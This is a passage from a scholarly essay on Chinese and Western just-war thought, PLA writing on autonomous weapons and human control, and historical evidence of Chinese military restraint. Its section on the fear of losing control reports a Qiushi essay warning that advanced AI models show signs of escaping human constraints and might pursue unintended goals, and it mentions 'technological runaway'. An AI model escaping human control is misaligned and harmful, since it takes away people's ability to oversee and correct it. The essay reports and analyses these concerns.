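The traditions agree fairly well about the harbour guns, and for overlapping reasons. People have had the chance to stay out of the zone, somebody can stop the firing, and the guns cannot invade anyone. A fishing boat with a broken radio could still sail into the zone, and Western lawyers and Confucians would both want the officer to hold fire if she had any doubt. The main dissenters are supporters of the dignity argument, though they might accept guns that warn people first, since a warning treats them as people who can understand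 it and turn back.

The swarm fails most of the tests, and the traditions agree most closely on distinction. A Western lawyer objects that the profile will catch civilians, while a Confucian objects that an army should not kill the people it came to help. Xunzi and the scholars of Qin denied protection to a guilty ruler's helpers, so a profile that included a man's companions would suit them. Modern law, however, protects civilians who only sympathise with fighters or shelter them.

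Besides autonomy, these verdicts depend on where the weapon operates, how long it searches, whether it targets people or equipment, and whether anyone can call it off. If the drones targeted only tanks in an empty desert, the objection about distinction would mostly disappear.

If engineers instead improved the original swarm until it made fewer mistakes than infantry and behaved as predictably as artillery, the arguments about distinction and responsibility would lose most of their force, as would any argument on Ivanhoe's model. A Vatican diplomat could still object on behalf of the people the swarm kills. A follower of Mencius could also object, but mainly because of what happens to rulers and soldiers who never have to see the people they are killing.

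## What Chinese Party and military writings say

The modern Chinese army took its idea of just war from Mao Zedong more than from Mencius. Lo notes in *The art of war corpus and chinese just war ethics* that Mao revived the old term *yizhan*, and Chinese writers still use its modern form. Much of what Mao meant by it came from Lenin, who wrote in 1915 that if Morocco declared war on France, its war would be just and defensive no matter who attacked first, because Morocco was the oppressed side. Mao wrote in 1936 that every war in history is either just or unjust, and in 1938 that progressive wars are just and wars that impede progress are unjust.

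Mencius judged a war by who had sent the army and whether the conquered people were pleased afterwards. Mao instead judged a war by whether it served progress, and in practice the Communist Party decides what counts as progress. Mao kept the old idea that war can end war, but he dismissed the duke of Song's scruples as "asinine ethics".

Mao also gave his soldiers rules of conduct. The "Eight Points for Attention", which the army still teaches, forbid them to damage crops, take liberties with women or ill-treat captives. His reasons were mostly practical. Guerrillas lived among peasants and needed their help, and enemy soldiers were more likely to surrender if they expected decent treatment, as Sunzi had seen. In 1940, when the Communists were clashing with the Nationalists while both fought Japan, Mao told his side to fight only on just grounds, to its own advantage and with restraint, by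 which he meant stopping once they had beaten off an attack. Chinese officials still quote this formula.

### Who fires the first shot

Active defence, China's official military doctrine, also goes back to Mao's writings of 1936. The government's 2015 paper on military strategy repeats his promise that China will not attack unless attacked. It also pairs strategic defence with offence in operations and tactics.

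How much the promise restrains China depends on what Beijing counts as an attack. The 2001 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the army's Academy of Military Sciences, distinguishes a political first shot from a tactical one. If a country or organisation violates China's sovereignty, it has fired the political shot, and the Chinese army may then fire the first tactical one. The same reasoning would apply to Lenin's example of Morocco. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan 2021), a study from the American research centre CNA, concludes that active defence includes first strikes and possibly pre-emption. It relies on a report from the Pentagon, which is hardly a neutral source, but the Chinese textbook supports the conclusion.

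American doctrine is no stricter. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the United States reserved a right to act against threats even if it did not know when or where an enemy would attack, and it invaded Iraq the next year.

Xi Jinping has added a claim about national character, saying in 2014 that the Chinese have no gene for invading others. In Berlin earlier that year, he quoted the *Sima fa*'s warning that a state which loves war will perish however large it is. The sentence goes on to warn that a state which forgets war is in danger however peaceful the world is. Xi has also drawn on the book to justify fighting. In 2020, at the seventieth anniversary of China's entry into the Korean War, he said that China had to answer invaders in a language they understood, by using war to stop war.

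A claim that a nation is peaceful by nature restrains its government less than a norm does. When a government breaks a norm, others can hold the breach against it. But if the Chinese are peaceful by nature, any war China fights must have been forced on it. The government's 2019 defence paper says that the People's Republic has never started a war, and the official name for its 1979 invasion of Vietnam is a "counterattack in self-defence". Americans reason this way as well. George W. Bush called the United States "a peaceful nation" in the speech announcing that he had begun bombing Afghanistan.

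### A just cause without rules of conduct

Lo finds that writers in Chinese army publications understand the general idea of just war but acknowledge only *jus ad bellum*, the question of when going to war is just. A few military scholars on the mainland and in Taiwan have briefly recognised that the old texts also contain rules of conduct in war. The omission makes sense if a war's justice lies in its political purpose, because soldiers' behaviour then cannot make the war more or less just.

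Later editions of *The Science of Military Strategy* do not seem to have filled the gap. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) is a short commentary on the 2020 edition, published by China's National Defense University. Mayer finds much in that edition about AI and the Party's "absolute leadership" of the army, but reports no new ethics of conduct. Mayer also asserts that the Chinese army faces fewer ethical limits than Western armies. That may be true, but a strategy textbook is a poor place to look for ethical limits, and the commentary does not discuss what Chinese officers have written about ethics elsewhere.

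China's criminal code does set rules for how soldiers behave in war. A soldier who ill-treats prisoners of war can go to prison, and one who cruelly harms or robs innocent residents in a war zone can, in the worst cases, be sentenced to death. Lo's finding is therefore narrower than it sounds. Army writers treat these rules as matters of law and discipline, not as part of what makes a war just.

Since 2003, regulations for the army's political officers have listed "legal warfare" among their tasks, alongside propaganda and psychological operations. This largely means presenting China's conduct as lawful and the enemy's as criminal. American officers know the practice as "lawfare", a term that Charles Dunlap, a US Air Force lawyer, popularized in 2001.

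Since Lo wrote, army newspapers have begun to mention the law of war when they discuss AI. Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, describes a 2021 debate in the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), over whether unmanned weapons will take the leading role in war. One contributor, Liang, welcomed wars fought almost entirely by machines because few people would die in them. The other, Hong, answered that people must keep the "right to fire" and called military ethics the moral foundation of the law of war. Metcalf points out that Hong's argument rests on the law of war rather than on anything specific to the PLA.

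The United States has thorough written rules for conduct in war, including a public Pentagon law of war manual of more than a thousand pages. Yet in September 2025 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". A manual is therefore only partial evidence of how an army will fight, and the same applies to any Chinese manual that may come to light.

### Taiwan

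A war over Taiwan would be the hardest test of China's claims of restraint. On March 14, 2005, the National People's Congress passed the Anti-Secession Law by 2,896 votes to none, with two abstentions. Article 8 requires the state to use "non-peaceful means" if separatists bring about Taiwan's secession in fact, if "major incidents" occur that would entail secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are exhausted. China's cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which commands the army, decide when one of these conditions has been met and report to the legislature afterwards.

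The law covers most of the criteria a just war theorist would look for. The cause is territorial integrity, the authority is the central government, and the last trigger, the exhaustion of peaceful means, resembles last resort. Article 9 adds rules of conduct by telling the state to do its utmost to protect civilians in Taiwan and keep losses down. But the triggers are vague. Beijing could decide that peaceful means were exhausted after a change of mood in Taipei or among its own leaders, and no outside body could overrule it.

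Article 3 of China's Anti-Secession Law calls Taiwan a question left over from the Chinese civil war and an internal affair. On this view, the UN Charter's ban on force between states does not apply. Under the doctrine of active defence, a declaration of independence by Taiwan would count as a political first shot, and a Chinese blockade or landing would count as a response. Beijing could therefore start a war over Taiwan and still say that it had kept its promise not to attack first.

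Official language about a war over Taiwan closely resembles that of the classical punitive expedition, in which an army punishes the guilty and spares everyone else. Xi said in 2019 that the option of force was aimed at foreign interference and a tiny number of separatists, not at the people of Taiwan. In 2024 China's top court, prosecutors and security ministries issued guidelines under which leading separatists can face the death penalty in the gravest cases. Beijing has a better case for its authority to wage such a war than King Xuan of Qi did, because it presents itself as a superior correcting a subordinate, which is what Mencius required.

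Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much weaker on consent. Mencius told the king of Qi to annex Yan only if that would please its people, and polls in Taiwan have found for decades that only a small minority want unification soon. Beijing replies that all Chinese people, including those on the mainland, must decide Taiwan's future together, but Mencius's condition concerned only the people being annexed.

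China is not unique in this. Abraham Lincoln also used force to stop a secession that most white Southerners supported. His government treated the Confederacy as a rebellion, but in 1863 it issued the Lieber Code, which gave captured Confederates the treatment due to prisoners of war without recognising their government. China could likewise apply the whole law of armed conflict in Taiwan without recognising its government.

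The United States might well fight in such a war. Its Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 treats any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force as a matter of "grave concern". Both governments would then claim to be defending something, so neither would consider itself bound by a rule on weapons that applied only to the aggressor.

The word "internal" also matters for treaty drafting, because Beijing could argue that a limit on autonomous weapons covering only wars between states did not apply in Taiwan. The members of the CCW dealt with a similar problem in 2001 by extending the convention to civil wars. China accepted that change in 2003 and the United States in 2009. But the amended text lets members choose a different scope for later protocols, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would have to state that it covers civil wars.

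### People, machines and victory

In October 2017 Xi told a Party congress that the army should speed up "military intelligentization". Chinese officers have since written a great deal about intelligentized warfare, in which AI is used throughout sensing, command and weapons. Pollpeter and Kerrigan collected 52 articles on the subject, published between the day of Xi's speech and December 2020 in six outlets tied to the Party, the government or the army. More than two thirds appeared in the *PLA Daily*. Censors and editors approve such articles, but the articles are not orders or plans. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that they may not match the technology the army is developing.

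Thirty-four of the articles discuss how people and machines should work together. Most writers expect people to stay in command, especially over strategy, while machines get considerable freedom in battle. Two authors would have people pick the targets and set the mission while machines scout, strike and assess the damage. Another insists that commanders at every level give combat orders personally, and that total autonomy for machines would be a disaster for humanity. A minority think battles will become too fast for people, who will end up assisting machines.

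Many of the writers who want people in command base their case on Mao's 1938 claim that people, not weapons, decide wars. They say machines cannot match a commander's cunning or a soldier's courage, and that the PLA's own victories over stronger enemies prove it. Because this argument is about how to win, it would give the army a reason to replace people if machine commanders began to beat human ones reliably.

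Some of the same writers think AI favours whoever strikes first, and one calls striking first an "eternal winning mechanism". Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no discussion of how a first strike might cause a war to escalate. According to Lawfare, other Chinese experts have since expressed fears that fast, opaque systems could make conflicts escalate out of control. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that many Chinese defence experts have misgivings about using AI that the army cannot trust.

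Eleven of the 52 articles raise ethical issues. The writers worry that machines will confuse civilians with soldiers, that operators far from the battle will grow numb to killing, and that nobody will be held responsible for mistakes. Western philosophers have similar concerns. One author proposes a rule for assigning responsibility. When a machine such as an air defence system acts too fast for anyone to intervene, its developer would be liable. When people and machines decide together, the people would be responsible for human errors, and when AI only advises, the commander would be responsible for everything. Sparrow, who holds programmers blameless, would reject making developers liable.

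Another writer, Yuan Yi, proposed in the *PLA Daily* that one of the major powers, which he did not name, should be the first to promise not to develop highly automated weapons or use them offensively. The proposal's publication in the army's own newspaper is still notable, because China would have to give something up if it made such a promise. Much of the other ethical writing concerns American behaviour. Several authors mention civilians killed by American drones, and two claim that a third of the dead are civilians.

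### Ethics in translation

Zhu Qichao directs an institute for national security and military strategy at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. With Long Kun, then a master's student there, he translated *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's 2018 book on autonomous weapons. Zhu and Long (2019) reviewed the book for a Chinese strategy journal in *自主武器如何变革未来战争*. They call the book's treatment of ethics its best part and retell Scharre's story of the girl with the goats.

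Zhu and Long divide the ethical debate into consequentialism and deontology, which judges an act by rules instead of results. The philosophers they draw on are Michael Walzer and Peter Asaro, both American. They find that current AI can hardly satisfy the legal principles of distinction, proportionality and unnecessary suffering, and they argue that handing machines full power over life and death would free war from the law that restrains it. Their criticisms of Scharre are mostly political, and none is that his ethics is Western. They object that he calls Syria and Iraq rogue states, uses the Japanese name for islands that China claims, and describes China as a surveillance state.

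Metcalf suggests that a Chinese military researcher who is worried about accountability will often summarise Western scholars who share the worry, because the PLA treats its plans for new technology as secret and recommending policy is the Party's business. If so, Zhu and Long's summary is mild evidence of their own views. The weakness of this method is that a reader can read almost any opinion into a summary.

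Chinese military writers sometimes apply the classics to AI, but they nearly always choose Sunzi. The writers Pollpeter and Kerrigan study use him as a guide to strategy, quoting his ideal of winning without fighting when they explain how better algorithms, or attacks on an enemy's morale and perceptions, could bring victory.

Articles that use Mencius, Mozi or the *Sima fa* to argue for limits on autonomous weapons seem to be rare. Pollpeter and Kerrigan report none among the 52 articles they studied, and Zhu and Long cite no classical Chinese text. Metcalf discusses a PLA-funded 2021 paper on the ethics of these weapons, written by scientists at Zhu's university, that cites only sources from outside China. A few such articles may exist in philosophy journals, which these studies did not search. But the Chinese officers who write about the ethics of AI mostly use the same concepts as their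 American counterparts. That makes talks between them easier, and it also means their agreement owes little to ancient Chinese tradition.

The PLA's ethics training uses tradition for a different purpose. According to Metcalf, instructors appeal to traditional and socialist values such as selflessness and collectivism to turn recruits who care about money and mobile phones into obedient soldiers.

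### One position or several

Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, try to explain why China repeatedly supports a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defines them so narrowly that the ban would spare any AI China regards as beneficial. They examine China's economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy, and find that people in each area have their own working idea of how much control humans should keep. These ideas pull China's position in different directions, so they attribute its ambiguity partly to different groups within a large state wanting different things.

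Ellis (2026), in *Silver Tongued*, a master's thesis from National Chengchi University in Taipei, interprets the ambiguity as deliberate. Ellis coded 31 documents line by line, 15 for international audiences and 16 for domestic ones, and concludes that Beijing tailors its message to the audience, showing commitment to regulation abroad while keeping the freedom at home to govern the weapons on its own terms.

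Both theories predict contradictory documents, so contradictions alone cannot decide between them. Following individual institutions would help. If the same ministry changed its message with the audience, that would support Ellis. If each institution said the same thing everywhere but disagreed with the others, that would favour Qiao-Franco and Bode. The phrase "human control" appears in both Ellis's domestic and international documents, so Chinese officials do not reserve it for foreigners.

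### The Party and the gun

A rival explanation for China's support of human control is the Party's need to command its military, which has little to do with protecting victims. Mao wrote in 1938 that the Party commands the gun and the gun must never command the Party. The PLA still belongs to the Communist Party, and a weapon that chooses its own targets is briefly under nobody's command. Metcalf argues that this is the PLA's overriding problem with autonomy. The PLA wants the benefits of AI, but its current doctrine does not accept a machine taking over from its operator. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026), which surveys official, military and academic sources, also identifies Party-led human control as one of three principles that define the Chinese debate, along with the belief that ethics depends on each sovereign state and the strategic use of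 ambiguity.

Metcalf's evidence partly weakens the explanation. None of the writings on AI ethics that he examined mentions the Party. He suggests its role may be too obvious to need stating. That is plausible in an army whose ethics textbooks mention the Party so often, but it means he infers the motive rather than finding it in the texts.

The Party's interest in control could also lead it to favour machines. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army into Beijing against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square, and he went to prison for it. On Mayer's reading, the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* presents AI as a way to speed up centralised decisions rather than give junior commanders more freedom, and such systems could let leaders watch operations in detail. If machines reliably follow orders, a leadership that distrusts its officers may decide they are the safer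 choice, because they would not refuse as Xu did.

### The fear of losing control

Chinese leaders have become more worried about that proviso. On November 16, 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* under the name Qing Yuan. Qing (2026) warns that the most advanced AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that in an intelligence explosion, a rapid and possibly self-reinforcing rise in AI's abilities, they could develop goals that people did not intend and threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage on November 27.

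Qing also writes that armies are deploying autonomous platforms faster, that AI command systems leave less time to decide, and that a misjudgement by an algorithm could quickly escalate a conflict. Qing argues that existing law is poorly suited to autonomous weapons and leaves unclear who is responsible for war crimes. The essay calls for AI to remain under human control at all times, but does not say that those humans must answer to the Party.

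Qing's explanation of why governments draw different ethical lines on autonomous weapons does not involve just war. Americans and Europeans start from the rights of the individual, Qing argues, while developing countries balance the individual against the public interest and care more about a fair chance to develop. Countries that agree on general principles therefore struggle to turn them into rules. Qing recommends a long dialogue on autonomous weapons but wants cooperation to start with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. Qing blames the lack of trust on "certain countries" and their export controls, clearly meaning the United States.

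It is unclear how much weight the essay carries. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Other readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it does not ask anyone to slow down. A 2019 article by AI specialists at the Academy of Military Sciences, which Metcalf summarises, had already listed machines that might enslave humanity among the risks of military AI. In January 2025 the *PLA Daily* gave a full page to an article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng on war and artificial general intelligence, according to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* (2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers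 have been preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers warn about.

Officials often give several reasons at once. MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* reports that in March 2026 the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin, responding to reports about the US military's use of AI, said that military AI should be human-led. TRT World quotes him as warning that letting algorithms decide life and death erodes ethical restraint and accountability and risks "technological runaway". He was criticising American campaigns in Venezuela and Iran, so the statement is weak evidence about China's own rules.

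### Telling the reasons apart

Concern for victims, commitment to Party command, and fear of runaway AI all motivate calls for "human control", but they lead to different recommendations in particular cases, which the table sets out.

| Case | Concern for victims | Party command | Fear of runaway AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A drone reliably follows orders that let it kill soldiers who are surrendering | Forbid | Allow | Allow |
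| A lieutenant who can see the target may refuse a strike that headquarters ordered | Allow, even require | Forbid | Allow |
| AI lets the top leadership direct every unit | Depends on the orders | Welcome | Allow only if people can check and stop it |
| Engineers prove that a weapon always does what its commander intends | Keep a person for the sake of dignity | A person is no longer needed | A person is no longer needed |

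The lieutenant is the most useful case for distinguishing an ethical rule from one designed for political control. An ethical rule requires someone who knows what is happening and is free to refuse, while a rule for political control requires someone who will carry out the leadership's decision, and it works worse the more freedom that person has. Chinese writers who say that "humans" must decide seldom say which humans, so most of their sentences fit either kind of rule.

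Some passages fit one reason better than the others. The worries about civilians and about numbness to killing make little sense as defences of Party command, because an operator who is numb to killing can still obey orders. Mao's argument that people decide wars fits none of the columns, because it is about what wins wars. The *Qiushi* essay fits the last column best, although its remark about war crimes is an ethical reason.

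American policy would have mixed results on the same tests. The stated purpose of Directive 3000.09 is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", or attacks that commanders did not want. This is mainly a concern about control, although the directive also requires commanders to follow the law of war. The lieutenant could invoke American soldiers' duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, but a refusal can end in a court martial if the judge thinks the order was lawful.

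The PLA's internal rules for approving strikes would be the best evidence of whether its restraint comes from ethical concern or from Party command. PLA units have political commissars, officers who represent the Party and share authority with the commander. A requirement to check for civilians before allowing a weapon to fire would suggest ethical concern, while a requirement to get the commissar's consent would suggest Party command. China has not published rules of either kind.

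## Whether ideals of restraint have predicted Chinese behaviour

China keeps its rules for approving strikes secret, but historians know a good deal about its wars. If ideals of restraint have guided Chinese rulers, some should have held back from wars they could have won. Political scientists have looked for such cases, mostly in dynastic history, but disagree about how many there are and whether the rulers who held back did so on principle.

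### The Ming dynasty and the Mongols

For most of the twentieth century, Western scholars assumed that Confucianism had made Chinese strategy defensive, and the Great Wall was their favourite example. In *Cultural Realism*, Johnston (1995) tested this assumption against the Ming dynasty's (1368–1644) dealings with the Mongols to the north.

Johnston first defined strategic culture narrowly enough that evidence could refute his claims about it. In his definition, leaders who share a strategic culture give similar answers to three questions: whether war is a normal part of human affairs, whether one side's gain is always the other's loss, and whether violence works. Their answers produce a ranking of strategies. People who think war is constant, enemies implacable and force effective will prefer attack to static defence, and static defence to accommodation, which includes treaties, trade and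 gifts. People who give the opposite answers will reverse the order. If the texts had ranked the strategies inconsistently, Johnston would have had to conclude that China had no single strategic culture.

He looked for the rankings in the Seven Military Classics, which candidates for military office studied for their examinations. His main tool was cognitive mapping, in which the researcher picks out every causal claim in a text, such as "good government makes the people loyal" or "loyal troops win battles", and joins them with arrows. The map shows which actions the author thought would make the state secure, and how.

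Johnston found two rankings of strategies in the classics. In the one he calls Confucian-Mencian, a ruler wins over his enemies by good government and generosity, and fights only when he cannot avoid it. In the other, which he calls "parabellum" after the Latin saying that whoever wants peace should prepare for war, a ruler attacks when he is strong enough, and otherwise defends himself or buys peace until he is. The military writers' term for this is *quan bian*, absolute flexibility. On Johnston's maps of the texts' arguments, virtue seldom led directly to the enemy's defeat. The texts mostly placed the gentle methods in the age of the sage-kings and gave few details of how to use them. Johnston concluded that the Confucian-Mencian language was largely for show and that the parabellum view guided decisions.

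To check this, he mapped the reasoning in the memorials (policy papers) that Ming officials sent to the emperor about the Mongols. The officials argued in the parabellum way, and those who recommended treaties tended to describe them as temporary. The dynasty's conduct also fitted, since it launched most of its offensives in its first quarter, when it was strongest, and relied more on walls and payments as its advantage shrank.

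One historian who reviewed the book objected that Johnston counted attacks on Mongols raiding inside Ming territory as offensive. By that standard, Mozi's followers would have been on the offensive if they had left the walls of Song to drive off the army of Chu. The reviewer also noted that Johnston treated almost any advice to hold back as a response to weakness, without asking why the dynasty was weak. If officials kept the army small because they valued civil virtues over military ones, their ideals helped cause the weakness that, in Johnston's account, explains their restraint.

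Johnston's choice of case also favoured his conclusion. The Mongols had ruled all of China until 1368 and continued to raid it, so even a sincere Confucian was less likely to trust them than any other neighbour. The memorials are good evidence of Ming officials' views on the northern frontier but weaker evidence of their views on Korea.

Another difficulty, which Johnston himself raised, is that structural realism also predicts that the Ming would attack when strong. Structural realists hold that states expand when they can, whatever their culture, because no higher power protects them. Johnston replied that the parabellum assumptions survived both when China was one of several rival states and when no neighbour could threaten its existence. When secure, the empire could have ignored the tribes on its border or bought them off, but it often attacked them.

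Johnston also found years early in the dynasty when the Ming had the upper hand and did not attack. He suggests, only as a possibility to investigate, that emperors still establishing their right to rule wanted to look magnanimous, and that their Confucian statements went with some real restraint. Even language adopted for show can restrain a ruler while he needs his audience's approval. These years are the kind of evidence that the case for Confucian restraint needs, because the rulers were strong enough to attack.

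### When ideals made war more likely

Yuan-kang Wang's *Harmony and War* (2011) tested whether Confucianism made China peaceful by studying the Song dynasty (960–1279) as well as the Ming. Historians usually consider these the dynasties that Confucianism influenced most, so if it ever made China peaceful, it should have done so then. Wang found that rulers in both dynasties paid close attention to the balance of power, expanded when they had the advantage, and used Confucian arguments to justify decisions they had made on other grounds.

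In the late 1540s, however, Confucian ideas helped persuade the Ming court to plan an attack on the Mongols, even though the Ming were weak and the balance of power called for caution. Officials thought it intolerable for barbarians to hold land that had once been Chinese. The emperor later changed his mind, and in 1548 he ordered the execution of Zeng Xian, the general who had proposed the campaign.

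An American naval officer who reviewed Wang's book in Strategic Studies Quarterly accepts his case against Confucian pacifism but not his claim that the balance of power explains China's wars. By Wang's account, Ming power reached its lowest point in the mid-sixteenth century, yet the court took more than twenty years to change from defence to accommodation and launched ten offensive campaigns in the meantime. The reviewer adds that the strong emperors in Wang's cases often had personal reasons for fighting. One Song emperor wanted to prove himself an able leader, and the Ming emperor Yongle invaded Vietnam in a rage at a usurper's treachery. Strength gave these rulers the opportunity to fight, but it does not explain when they did so.

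### Conquerors who quoted the classics

In *Confucian Pacifism or Confucian Confusion?*, Victoria Hui (2018) accuses many international relations scholars of treating philosophy as history. They list Confucian ideals such as benevolence and harmony and conclude that imperial China's foreign policy followed them. Hui compares this to describing Western history from Immanuel Kant's essay on perpetual peace.

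Hui's main example is *Ancient Chinese Thought, Modern Chinese Power*, by Yan Xuetong, a prominent scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. To show that ancient leaders needed moral authority, Yan and a co-author quote the Qin general Bai Qi on consoling the fearful and punishing those who have abandoned the Way. Bai Qi was responsible for the massacre of prisoners in 260 BCE, and the old records credit him with killing more than 1.5 million enemy soldiers in all. Hui acknowledges that Yan describes Confucius and Mencius as supporters of just wars, not as pacifists, but she argues that the idea of just war made conquest easier to defend.

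The Han emperor Wu made Confucianism the official doctrine in 136 BCE and then sent armies into Korea, Vietnam and the northern steppe. Mencius had reserved punitive war for a ruler with Heaven's mandate, and had said that Heaven sees through the eyes of the people. Under the empire, the reigning emperor held the mandate by definition, so anyone who defied him lacked virtue and deserved punishment. The Yongle emperor proclaimed that his occupation of Vietnam expressed love for all living things. In the eighteenth century the Qianlong emperor, whose armies wiped out the Zunghar Mongols as a people, said that he did not approve of war but that this one was unavoidable, which was the exception Laozi had allowed.

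Chinese officials knew that the classics could be used for war. When Tibet asked the Tang court for Confucian texts around 730, one official advised against sending them, because the *Odes* would teach the Tibetans how to use armies and the *Zuo zhuan* would teach them deceit. The court sent the books anyway. The Song, who were more afraid of their neighbours, banned the export of works on statecraft, even to Confucian Korea.

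Hui's evidence shows that Confucian doctrine did not prevent these conquests and that rulers used it to justify them. It is weaker support for her conclusion that ideals of peace played at most a minor role, because she looks mainly at wars. An emperor who decided not to invade had no reason to proclaim it. Hui can fairly answer that scholars who believe in Confucian peace have to find evidence of decisions not to invade.

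### Fifteen countries not to invade

In *East Asia Before the West* (2010), David Kang, one of the scholars Hui criticises, counts only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841. These were the Yongle emperor's war in Vietnam and Japan's invasion of Korea in the 1590s. Europe's great powers fought each other in most decades of the same period. In Hui's summary, Kang attributes the rarity of these wars to a shared Confucian civilisation. Korea, Vietnam and Japan admired China and accepted a lower formal rank, and China did not try to conquer them. The steppe peoples rejected Confucian culture, and China's relations with them remained violent.

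Kang's division of East Asia may be compatible with Johnston's work, because the memorials Johnston studied all concern the violent half. Ming officials could have applied parabellum reasoning to the Mongols and more Confucian reasoning to the Koreans.

Hui objects that when China was divided, its states fought each other repeatedly although all were culturally Chinese, and that the Mongols and Manchus seemed to accept Chinese civilisation while they ruled China and to reject it once they had lost power there. Hui also points out that, in a passage Kang quotes, Vietnam's kings acknowledged Chinese superiority to keep China out of their affairs, so the peace may have rested on submission rather than admiration. Kang's count also leaves out some fighting. The Manchus invaded Korea twice shortly before they took Beijing in 1644, and Qianlong sent an army into Vietnam in 1788. Even with those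 wars added, the total is small for almost five centuries.

The Ming founder left a direct test of this restraint in his *Ancestral Injunctions*, which named fifteen countries that his descendants must not invade, including Korea, Japan and Vietnam. He feared that later emperors would rely on China's wealth and strength and start wars without cause for a moment's glory. He mentioned the lives that would be lost, but he also argued that these countries were remote, that their land could not supply China and that their people would be of little use. He made an exception of the northern frontier, where he told his successors to train their armies and stay alert.

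Yongle, the founder's son, invaded Vietnam eight years after his father's death. The Vietnamese rebelled and wore down the occupying army. Yongle's grandson withdrew it in 1427, after he and his advisers recalled the founder's instructions. The rule had not stopped Yongle from invading, but it gave his discouraged grandson an honourable way to end the war. No Ming emperor invaded Korea or Japan, but such invasions would have been expensive, so it is hard to say how much the founder's instructions mattered.

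### The wars of the People's Republic

For the period after 1949, scholars can use datasets that code many countries by the same rules. In his book, Johnston cites figures from a project led by Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld, which records crises in which leaders saw a serious threat, had little time to respond and thought war likely. The table gives the crises in which each state used violence, from 1949 to 1985 for China and from 1927 to 1985 for the other countries.

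| State | All crises with violence | Territorial crises with violence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 8 of 11 (73%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Soviet Union | 27% | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| United States | 18% | 0 of 11 |
| Britain | 12% | 1 of 12 (8%) |

China's high percentages come from few cases, so two or three different outcomes would have changed them substantially. The comparison also mixes unlike situations. The United States got involved in crises all over the world, often only diplomatically, and had no disputed land borders in this period. All of China's violent crises took place on or near its borders. Its leaders were also new to power and had just won a civil war that they considered unfinished while Taiwan remained outside their control.

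The choice of years matters as much, because a comparison that began in 1990 would make the United States look more warlike than China. China has not fought a full-scale war since 1979, and its last deadly naval battle was in 1988. Since then the United States has invaded Panama, Afghanistan and Iraq, bombed Yugoslavia and Libya, and this year fought in Venezuela and Iran. The Military Intervention Project at Tufts University counts nearly 400 American interventions since 1776, including threats and displays of force, and about half of them date from 1950 or later.

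Johnston later mapped Mao Zedong's writings and found the parabellum ranking there too. He also compared China's share of the major powers' capabilities with its rivals' shares in the year before each crisis. The balance had moved towards China before three violent crises with the United States, the first in Korea in 1950, and before the clash with the Soviet Union in 1969 and the invasion of Vietnam in 1979. Before a crisis over Taiwan in 1962, it had moved towards the United States, and China did not fight.

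Johnston's measure of relative strength is rough, since the Americans were vastly stronger than China in 1950 by any count, even if the gap had narrowed slightly. In *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008), Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, instead measured China's position in each of its territorial disputes. He found 23 disputes since 1949, and China offered compromises in 17 and used force in 6, usually when it thought its control over the disputed land was slipping. On this evidence, Beijing fought because it feared losing control of territory, while Johnston's figures suggest it fought when its prospects were improving. Both could be true if China's leaders waited until they felt strong enough to stop a local decline.

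China's sudden gain in strength since the 1980s is harder for Johnston to explain. If Chinese coercion rose with relative power, wars should have become more frequent. Instead they stopped, though China has pressed its neighbours at sea with coastguard ships, fishing militias and new artificial islands. This may partly reflect a new preference among Chinese leaders for cheaper methods. *Caveat Emptor*, a set of lecture slides (Johnston 2023), describes several strategic cultures within today's China, including an internationalist one that sees development as good for everybody and trusts institutions to limit conflict.

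Stevens (2026), in *Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment*, finds in most of the seven military classics a preference for a sudden, overwhelming first blow, followed by withdrawal before the enemy can recover. China followed this pattern in 1962, when its troops overran Indian positions in the Himalayas, then stopped fighting after a month and withdrew behind the line of actual control. It did so again in 1969, when its troops ambushed Soviet soldiers on a river island and then retreated to their own bank. In 1979 China invaded Vietnam to "teach a lesson" and soon left, but the war killed an estimated 20,000 Chinese troops, and Vietnam kept its army in Cambodia.

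Stevens also thinks China chooses to act when an opponent is alone or distracted. It took the western Paracel Islands in 1974 as South Vietnam was collapsing, and Mischief Reef two years after the Philippines closed the American naval base at Subic Bay. China did not withdraw from either place, and in 1962 it kept Aksai Chin, the part of the disputed territory it most wanted.

Fighting short wars with limited aims is a kind of restraint, because such wars kill fewer people than long ones. But the reasons Stevens finds for this pattern are Sunzi's, and Sunzi was concerned with his own side's losses. The pattern also fits badly with China's largest war, in Korea, which lasted from 1950 to 1953. Stevens concedes that nobody can trace the influence of the classical texts on the leaders of the closed Xi era. Mao's reading is easier to trace. His school notes from 1913 seem to paraphrase the *Sima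 fa* on killing people to save people, but he later read Lenin and Clausewitz, who could have taught him similar lessons.

### Leaders who believe they are defending themselves

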